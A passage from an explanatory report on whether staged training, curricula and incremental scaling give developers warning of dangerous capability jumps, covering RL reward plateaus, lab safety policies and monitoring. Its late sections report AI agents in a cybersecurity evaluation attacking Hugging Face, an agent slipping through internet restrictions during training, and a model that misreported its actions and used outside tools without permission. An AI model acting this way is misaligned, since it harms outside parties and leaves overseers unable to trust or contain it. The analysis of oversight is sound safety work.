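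These recipes are only loosely easy-to-hard, and a switch of mixture could either smooth out a jump or cause one. New text might supply the simple examples that a half-learned ability lacked, and so make that ability grow more gradually. It might also supply the one missing part of an otherwise complete ability, which would then appear soon after the switch. We cannot tell which happens from Elgaar and Amiri's experiment, because their sorted runs had no such switches, or from the K2 flagship's losses, because they are not comparable between stages.

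A developer could check whether a new data mixture caused a jump by making two copies of the last checkpoint before the boundary, training one on the new mixture and the other on the old, and giving both the same tests every few hundred steps. If only the first copy improved sharply, the new mixture would be the likely cause. The tests would have to include problems from the coming stage, because a model can score perfectly on everything it has trained on and still have learned almost nothing about the next stage, as the 16-switch network did after its first stage.

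## What staged reinforcement learning does to jumps

Developers can also stage reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model gets no signal from a task that is too hard, so it cannot start learning that task without help, such as easier tasks or more generous rewards. Staging may therefore smooth out a jump, but it may also cause one that would not have happened otherwise.

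### Why a model learns nothing when every attempt fails

Most experiments in this area use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a verifier awards 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training then compares each attempt with the average of its group. In the version used by Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, the push towards or away from an attempt is its reward minus that average. For a group of 16 attempts, this gives:

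| Correct attempts | Group average | Push on each correct attempt | Push on each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | +0.9375 | −0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | +0.0625 | −0.9375 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

If one of 16 attempts happens to succeed, the update pushes the model strongly toward that attempt and weakly away from each of the 15 failures. If none succeeds, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update and the model can go on failing in the same way indefinitely.

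If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, about 81% of groups of 16 will contain a success. At once in a hundred, 15% will, and at once in a thousand, fewer than 2%. Each success makes further successes more likely, and these in turn provide more signal. An idealised model shows how abrupt the result can be. Suppose that a single adjustable number *θ* sets the chance of success, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θ*</sup>), and that training follows the average signal exactly. Then

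d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

If *p* starts at one in a thousand and training continues until it reaches 90%, *p* stays below 1% for the first 88% of the time. The climb from 10% to 90% takes less than 3% of the time. If *p* starts at one in ten thousand, training takes about ten times as long, but the climb from 10% to 90% takes exactly as long as before. Anything that raises the initial success rate will therefore make the jump happen sooner, but not more gradually.

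Real training shows the same pattern. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many steps and are then solved abruptly. It points out that the group rewards are zero throughout the wait, so they give no information about which unsolved problems the model is close to solving.

### A staged reward that made a jump possible

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of a jump that depended on staging. The team built DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles, some based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a written language for these factories and created new puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions in its training data.

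In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory must accept a robot if a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red, appears anywhere on its tape. Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. One of its failed designs rejected a robot at the first wrong colour, so at best it could recognise a tape that *began* with the sequence.

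The team first trained the model with a pass/fail reward, earned only if its factory passed every test case. Training stalled, as expected from the arithmetic of the groups. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases the factory passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts passing every test. This is probably because a bad design can earn a lot of partial credit. For example, a factory that recognises only tapes beginning with the sequence will still correctly reject every tape that doesn't contain it.

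Using one reward after the other worked. After a warm-up on partial credit, the team switched to pass/fail. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, eventually reaching nearly 100%. Its factories now went back to an earlier state after a wrong colour and continued checking for the sequence. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 processors, so the plateau lasted about a day and a third.

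This is a fairly pure case of staged training, and the stages produced the jump. With pass/fail rewards alone, the model would have stayed harmless at this task. The partial score would have given the developer little warning, because in the run trained only on partial credit, it rose and levelled off while the model produced almost no complete solutions.

The result probably extends to other models, because the team saw similar plateaus and jumps in a 14-billion-weight model from another developer and on other puzzles. But their published settings list only one random seed, so the figure of 450 steps could be quite different in another run. Staged rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to write simulations of bouncing balls, the model could already solve a few of the problems, and pass/fail rewards alone were enough for its success rate to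 jump to about 70% near step 200. On a harder family of factory puzzles, the warm-up failed and the model never produced a complete solution.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. In experience replay, they saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The slower rise is an advantage for safety because it leaves more time to test a model that has only part of the ability. Giving the model the test cases it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

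### Whether repeated sampling can reveal the next stage

These results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning can add. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. They found that the original model, given enough attempts at each problem, solves at least as many problems as the trained one. If this were always true, it would be very useful for safety, because a developer could discover what the next stage might bring out by sampling the current model many times.

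The factory puzzles are evidence against relying on this, since 128 attempts at each showed no sign of an ability that later became nearly perfect. The original model's chance of success may not have been exactly zero. If the team made 128 attempts at each of its 100 test puzzles, a model with a success rate of one in ten thousand would have had about a 28% chance of failing every time. But a test that needs millions of attempts to find an ability isn't practical.

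*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It reports that during ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but loses the ability to solve others. The total number of problems it can solve can fall even though it has gained new abilities. Some of these new abilities also disappear later in training. A developer who looks only at the total, or only at the final checkpoint, could therefore miss an ability that an intermediate checkpoint had.

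### When tasks are close enough together

Training on a mixture of tasks with small differences in difficulty can replace the long wait with steadier progress. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of when this happens. In the paper's task, the model gets a starting state and a list of changes to apply in order, and has to report the final state. It can already apply a single change, but it has to learn to find the right one in the list at each step. It gets a reward only if the final state is right.

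A problem's difficulty is its number of steps, *L*. The theory assumes a mixture of lengths, each *R* times the one before. With *R* = 2, the lengths could be 5, 10, 20 and 40, and with *R* = 8, they could be 5 and 40. Training draws equally from all the lengths from the beginning, but the model still learns the easy problems first, hence the paper's term "implicit curriculum".

If Δ is roughly the chance of getting a single step right, the chance of getting the whole problem right is about Δ<sup>*L*</sup>, and the training signal from problems of that length is proportional to

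Δ<sup>*L*</sup>(1 − Δ)

The first factor makes long problems useless at the start, because a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 33% of 5-step problems, 11% of 10-step problems and about 0.01% of 40-step problems. The second factor makes short problems useless once the model has mastered them. Longer problems also have a lower Δ at any moment, because the model's attention is spread over more entries in the list.

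When *R* is small, problems of the next length begin to provide a signal before those of the current length stop. Huang and colleagues call this the relay regime. When *R* is large, the short problems have almost stopped providing a signal before the long ones start. The remaining signal still sharpens the model's attention, but very slowly, and the success rate on long problems stays near zero for most of that time before rising rapidly.

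The theorems measure the wait from the moment the model solves 99% of problems at one length until it solves 1% at the next. Let *n* be the number of possible states and *C* the length of the shortest problems. Leaving out logarithms and a factor common to both cases, the wait grows as *n*<sup>*C*−1</sup> when *R* is large, and no faster than *n*<sup>*CR*/(*C*+*R*)−1</sup> when *R* is a moderate constant of at least 2. If the shortest problems have 10 steps, the exponent is 9 when *R* is large and at most about 0.67 when each length is double the last. Doubling the number of states would then multiply the wait by 512 in the first case and by at most about 1.6 in the second.

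Once the success rate at a given length reaches 1%, it soon reaches 99%, and the theorems give the same upper limit on the time this takes in both regimes. Small gaps therefore shorten the waits between levels, but the theory gives no reason to think they slow the rise at each level. Overall progress looks smoother because the model masters many closely spaced levels in quick succession.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that the network has a single attention layer, that the rest of it is fixed and already applies single changes almost perfectly, and that the number of states tends to infinity. "Large" means that *R* grows without limit as the number of states does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory defines difficulty only as length, whereas hard problems in practice may require rare skills that easy ones do not, or planning and search.

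### Experiments with small and large gaps

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network and a task with 96 states. The network learned 5-step problems almost perfectly when trained on them alone, but made almost no progress when trained only on 15-step or only on 45-step problems. When they mixed 5-, 15- and 45-step problems, the network progressed from one length to the next with shorter waits. When they mixed only 5- and 35-step problems, its success rate on the 35-step problems stayed near zero until the end of training.

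They then trained two real language models to multiply whole numbers, rewarding only exact answers. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers. When it trained on only five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. The larger model, with 4 billion weights, learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication separately, and some of what it learned carried over to numbers of up to nine digits.

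In further runs, they mixed numbers of different lengths:

| Model | Small gaps (digits) | Large gaps (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 4 billion weights | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps, accuracy rose sharply at one length after another, and the models made some progress even on the longest numbers. With large gaps, accuracy plateaued for a long time before rising at the next length, and it stayed at zero on the longest numbers. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model because both of its mixtures end at nine digits, whereas the larger model's widely spaced mixture ends with a much harder task than its closely spaced one.

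These runs confirm that large gaps cause plateaus. They are weaker evidence that a jump eventually follows, because the hardest tasks showed no jump within 1,000 steps. The factory puzzles provide some of the missing evidence, because the plateau there did end in a jump.

The mixtures also show that a developer can't judge a gap from the task alone, because the same set of tasks could let one model improve gradually but contain a gap that another can't cross. Going from six digits to nine was part of a large-gap mixture for the smaller model, while going from six to ten was part of a small-gap mixture for the larger one.

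### Why the number of stages matters less than the gaps

Stages produced a jump in one of the two main results, while small stages smoothed progress in the other. The results are consistent if what matters is the distance the model has to cover between one success and the next. The factory puzzles had two stages of reward with a wide gap between them. Partial credit taught the model to pass many of the tests, but it then had to discover how to pass them all almost by chance. Huang and colleagues' closely spaced problems left no such gap. Adding stages therefore helps only if they divide the widest gap, much as smaller leaps shorten plateaus when a network learns a parity.

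Equal difficulty doesn't guarantee that a stage will do this. Sun and colleagues also tried to teach the model the same factory puzzles through a curriculum of easier families. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising patterns on the tape, while another practised treating the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The two intermediate families were about equally hard, but the copy that had practised patterns later mastered the target puzzles almost completely, while the one that had practised numbers never got beyond a low success rate.

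Prakash and Buvanesh found a similar contrast in a simpler puzzle. The model has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. A model with 1.5 billion weights never solved the version with ten branches of ten points each. When half the training problems had five branches of five points, the model learned the hard version too. Two other easy versions didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer. With branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack.

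It would be hard to know in advance which easy problems teach the right thing, so Prakash and Buvanesh also mixed all four versions in equal parts. This worked without anyone choosing between them. The result is convenient for a developer who wants the ability but less welcome to one who is worried about it, because an ordinary, varied collection of training problems may contain the missing step by accident.

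They also tested three more sophisticated methods, including two that reward individual steps of reasoning, and all three failed on the hard version. Those two methods judge a step by whether it makes a correct final answer more likely, so they also get no learning signal when no attempt succeeds. Partial credit in the factory puzzles avoided this problem because each test case gave its own result.

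Teachers can also create the missing steps from the hard problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) notes that reordering problems won't help a model that fails all of them. Its method starts the model partway through a teacher's solution. From there, some attempts succeed and others fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that small hints of this kind on problems just out of a model's reach increased the range of problems it could solve.

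In most of these experiments, the easy and hard tasks were mixed together from the start, and nobody stopped between stages to decide whether to continue. The experiments are good evidence about how far apart in difficulty tasks should be, but they provide little evidence about whether pausing to test would have caught anything.

### How far to raise the difficulty

If small gaps are better, a developer might keep giving the model slightly harder problems indefinitely. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested this on school mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion weights. They estimated each problem's difficulty from eight attempts at it. One version of the training always used medium-difficulty problems, which the model solved in three to five of the eight attempts. Another moved through five bands of increasing difficulty, advancing when progress stopped.

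By the fourth band, where the model succeeded in two to four of eight attempts, the staged version's accuracy on the final test averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.5% for the version that stayed at medium difficulty. After 100 more updates in the hardest band, the staged version fell to 64.1%. The same pattern appeared with all three random seeds. The differences are small and come from one model and one set of problems, but the comparison wasn't biased in favour of the staged version, because Li and colleagues reported the medium version's best test score from the whole run and chose the staged checkpoint without using the test.

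The decline doesn't show what would have happened with longer training on the hardest problems, and the experiment wasn't designed to detect jumps. Its most useful finding for staging is that the gaps in difficulty between tasks change during training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary training run. Of the 270 that began at medium difficulty, only 56 ended there. More than half of the 1,495 changed direction at least once, for example by becoming easier and then harder again. A developer who spaces the tasks carefully before training will probably have different gaps a few thousand steps later, and would have to measure them again between stages.

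### Easier to track, and sooner to arrive

Suppose a developer regards 40-step tasks as dangerous. In one hypothetical run, the model trains on 5-step and 40-step tasks. It masters the short ones by training step 100, but its success rate on the long ones stays at zero until training step 3,000, when it rises sharply. In another hypothetical run, the model trains on tasks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps and masters a new length every 100 training steps.

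With four lengths, the developer can watch the model master three of them and predict the next. But the dangerous ability arrives at step 400 instead of step 3,000, only 100 steps after the last warning, which is about seven hours at the speed of the factory experiment. With two lengths, the developer has much more time but can't predict when the ability will arrive. If training pauses automatically after each length, the shorter interval matters less, because the next 100 steps don't begin until someone allows them.

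As with a new data mixture, the warning also depends on testing tasks beyond the current stage. Prakash and Buvanesh trained one model only on graphs with five branches of five points, and it then solved about 65% of those with ten branches of ten, although the original model had never solved one. A developer who tested only the five-branch graphs would have seen only the expected success. In Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiment, success on several combinations of skills that the model had never practised together rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that a model that learned through rewards to combine skills in one task could also do so in a different task, if it already had the separate skills there. The tests therefore have to cover combinations and subjects that the training schedule leaves out.

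A developer might use the zero-reward problem as a safeguard by leaving out the tasks that lead up to a dangerous ability. This could work for a while, since models in several experiments made no progress across a wide gap. But the gap may be narrower than it looks. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes 98 hard mathematics problems that a model had failed on every attempt. When the researchers gave it a simpler subproblem drawn from the solution, without further training, it solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose to 46.9%. A developer who relies on such a gap should also test the model with hints, because users could supply them too.

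## Scaling models up in small steps and testing between them

A developer can also scale up in stages by training a series of models and limiting how many times more compute each gets than the last. This doesn't require knowing which easy tasks lead to which hard ones, because developers can measure and control compute. How well it works depends on how much ability can change from one model to the next.

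Scaling up in smaller steps takes more total compute. If each model is trained from scratch with *r* times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together use about 1/(*r* − 1) as much as the last. Hundredfold steps therefore add about 1% to the compute used for the last model, tenfold steps 11%, fourfold steps 33%, and doublings 100%. Testing checkpoints from one long run takes much less compute than training separate models, but a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has had no post-training, so it may show less capability than a finished model that used the same compute.

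### The case for smooth progress between models

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind makes four claims to support approximate continuity, its assumption that general capability rises fairly smoothly as inputs increase.

One argument against sudden jumps in AI is that large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve, because their research splits into many streams. If the streams depend on one another, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than its parts. Grace and colleagues searched for historical exceptions and found several cases in which some measure suddenly advanced by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. Grace still concluded that the probability of such a jump in AI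 is relatively low.

This argument applies only to abilities people are trying to improve. Thousands of researchers are trying to raise general ability, but hardly anyone is trying to make a model better at helping to build a biological weapon, so that ability could rise as a by-product without the same averaging. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that a radically new training method might follow its own scaling law and start well above the current one, though it considers this unlikely.

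The second claim is that broad measures of ability have so far not jumped suddenly. Owen found in 2024 that scores on two large collections of tasks were predictable across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the compute that the model itself used. Ruan and colleagues analysed eight standard tests across many families of models and found a common factor, something like general competence, that rose smoothly as compute grew 100,000-fold.

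These results are good evidence about averages, but the size of the errors also matters. In the earlier example, the danger level was 80 and the alarm was set at 60, so a forecast that could be wrong by 20 points would use up the entire warning margin. A developer taking smaller steps than Owen's would presumably make smaller errors.

The third claim is about single tasks, where Google DeepMind accepts that sudden gains do happen. Most of the sudden gains reported in the literature are below 50 percentage points, and the company found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. Its two examples are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a collection that researchers had chosen for its unusual scaling trends. Both gains came with roughly ten times the compute or more.

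If a score rose evenly from near zero to 90% over a tenfold step, each doubling would add about 27 points, and a developer who tested at every doubling would see the ability developing. Nobody can tell from the two end points whether the rise was even. Ruan and colleagues showed that some supposedly sudden abilities were predictable, and that testing only five models spread over many orders of magnitude can make a smooth rise look like a jump. But Google DeepMind concedes that people often discover the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them, and that success at the whole task is usually what matters.

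Finally, the company argues that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect future jumps. The possible reason it takes most seriously is threshold effects. For example, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, helps only in models above a certain size. However, that size is just the point at which chain of thought overtakes ordinary prompting, and average performance with chain of thought improves smoothly both below and above it.

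Together, the four claims make a good case that a modest increase in compute won't transform a model's abilities across the board. The case is weaker for any single ability, and one ability can be enough to do harm.

### How abrupt learning fits with smooth scaling

A series of models can improve smoothly even if each network learns abruptly during training. The imaginary network described earlier learns a thousand separate skills, each all at once. Suppose one model has 500 of these skills and its successor, trained with twice the compute, has 60 more. The score on a test with one question per skill rises from 50% to 56%, but the score on each of the 60 new skills rises from 0% to 100%.

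The score on a typical benchmark task is itself an average. Suppose a set of word problems draws on 20 of the skills, one per question. If two of these are among the 60 the successor picks up, its score on that set rises by 10 points. To go from near zero to 90% in one step, it would have to pick up about 18 missing skills together, which is practically impossible if each has a 12% chance (60 out of the 500 still missing).

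Other tasks need all their skills at once. If an attack takes ten skills and the first model has nine, there is a 12% chance that its successor can carry out the attack. Most benchmarks give credit question by question, so a low rate of dramatic jumps on them doesn't imply a low rate on tasks of this kind.

The elementary abilities in the abrupt-learning experiments hardly matter here, because a leading model and its successor both acquire them early in training.

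### Averages, single tests and danger levels

The record of 2025 and 2026 shows the same contrast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the recent growth of the best score at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 167. That increase of about 16 points a year is close to the earlier rate and does not look like a jump.

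The ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that are all solvable by people, around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September, or almost 100% with different supporting software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has seen sharp changes in performance on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

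Neither pattern tests approximate continuity directly, because all these figures are plotted against time rather than compute. Companies rarely publish the compute used for a model, and several models came out between March and September, so some of the ARC-AGI-3 rise may have been gradual in compute. Steady growth in compute could explain the index's steady growth, but so could uneven growth in compute that happened to offset uneven gains from it.

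The 32-step attack shows why a danger threshold tends to behave like a single test. The arithmetic is the same as for all-or-nothing scoring, if each step succeeds independently with the same probability:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% would add little to a broad index, but it would turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that works about half the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so the true curve will differ.

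Most published danger levels describe complete tasks of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the point where a system could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. An index score of 160 or 170 is very weak evidence of whether a model can provide that help.

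Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly an exception. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if general AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The second condition depends on a broad measure, but a doubling is hard to recognise until it has lasted for a while. It helps that the company can act when it only expects a doubling. The company has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it has proven difficult to define in practice.

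OpenAI wants to base thresholds on perplexity, an even smoother quantity that measures how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company regards perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity is usually *e* raised to the power of the loss. If K2-Horizon's losses are in the usual units, its flagship's perplexity fell from about 2.25 to 1.92 during mid-training, as the loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

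This would make steps easy to plan, because loss follows predictable curves. But a smooth loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular abilities, so the other tests would have to catch them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two more problems: laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through post-training while its official measure of progress hardly changed.

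### How far apart developers test

The early safety policies tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum commentary on the draft, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase. It also tested after every three months of post-training improvements, and in October 2024 extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to run frequent tests instead of developing better ones.

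In the earlier illustration, where each doubling of compute brings 12 points and the largest safe step is 15, OpenAI's rule would be safe, but Anthropic's would allow a gain of 24, which is over the limit. Those numbers are invented, but the difference between the rules worried people at the time. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It concludes that a model's risk could conceivably change with a threefold or smaller increase, which would make OpenAI's narrower interval wiser.

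Any fivefold increase contains at least one test under Anthropic's rule and two under OpenAI's, so the example doesn't show that a factor of four is too wide. It does show that a developer would have few chances, and possibly only one, to detect the ability while it is half-formed.

Anthropic's original policy compensated with a sixfold buffer. If a model passes only when reaching the danger level would take at least six times its effective compute, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, the model will still be at least a factor of 1.5 below that level when it is tested again. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large one should be. That explanation is honest, but dropping the buffer leaves the company open to the same objection as Google DeepMind's unspecified buffer.

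Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets its main schedule by the calendar. The company publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly.

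How much a model can gain between two reports then depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would mean growth of 81-fold. That gives the following steps:

| Growth in effective compute per year | In three months | In six months |
|---|---|---|
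| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |

At the slower rate, the calendar schedule is about as strict as the old rules. At the faster rate, a six-month interval allows a larger step than either old rule did, just when automated research would make close testing most valuable. The extra analyses are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on someone first judging that a model is significantly more capable or dangerous.

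OpenAI now defines its stages mainly by who has access to a model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of its risk management. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages: research in sealed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. These reviews limit who can use a new ability, but the ability grows during the research stage, before the first review.

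Under Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The company can choose to stop or to continue with stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR found that the policies it compared typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and include conditions for halting if safeguards are inadequate, though these matter only if the company follows them.

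### Whether a bad result stops development

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to keep to this regardless of what other developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

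The current policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Elsewhere, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". The proof that small steps prevent a dangerous model assumes that developers stop whenever the alarm goes off. If they stop only when no rival is close, the proof doesn't hold during a race.

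The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Analysts at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, are milder in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, where they say they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. Both points can be right. If the company would have broken the old promise under pressure, the staging it supported was less safe than it looked, and outsiders now know that.

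OpenAI did stop more than once in the months that followed. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale. This is staged scaling in the strict sense, with a small run serving as the test for a large one. The company restarted the large run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

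OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown. Its agents had attacked another company in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI classed the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Evidence of a dangerous ability led to stronger safeguards and a short delay, but it didn't prevent the model's release.

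Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another incident. It also cancelled the planned release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of why OpenAI cancelled it. In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

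GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which a bad test result blocked a model. It is also a relatively easy case, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own actions. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, and OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. The hard case for staged scaling is a model that behaves well, earns a lot of money and has a dangerous ability, and Astra came closer to that.

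On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a complete argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. This improves on a plan to consider pausing, because someone must now decide to continue, and training can pause without anyone choosing to stop it. But everyone with a veto works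 for the company, and OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines.

Competition remains the main obstacle. OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch the delay had nothing to do with safety incidents.

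OpenAI's November proposal would set a common rule requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the proposal comes from an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until someone does, a developer that takes small steps and stops when it should can still be overtaken by one that doesn't.

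### Harm during a stage

Two incidents in 2026 contradict the usual assumption in staged scaling that a model can do little damage until its test is over. In one, in July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

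According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. The evaluation was meant to show the developer what the models could do before anyone outside was exposed to them, but the harm occurred during the test itself.

The second incident happened during training, so no test at the end of that training phase could have prevented it. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This was far less serious than the July attack, but it came after the company had spent a month rebuilding its defences.

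In the formula for the largest safe step, the danger level depends on both the model and how well its test environment is sealed. If a model becomes dangerous to the public at an ability score of 80 but can break out of its test environment at 62, an alarm at 60 leaves a margin of only 2 points. A test error of 5 points exceeds that margin, so no step is small enough. Developers therefore have to strengthen containment before each increase in ability, because the evaluation itself exposes other people to the new model.

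OpenAI's response was to add checks during a stage. Since August, automated monitors have watched its more capable models during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers. An hour is very short compared with the interval between models, but software agents can do a lot in that time, so containment is still needed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

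Containment has to loosen when employees start using a model for real work, and tests may not have prepared them for what happens then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored access gradually. Starting with a small group of users evidently limited the exposure. But during internal use OpenAI depends more on the model behaving well, and much of its evidence about that behaviour comes from the earlier stage, when the model had fewer opportunities to do harm.

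## Whether good behaviour at one stage predicts the next

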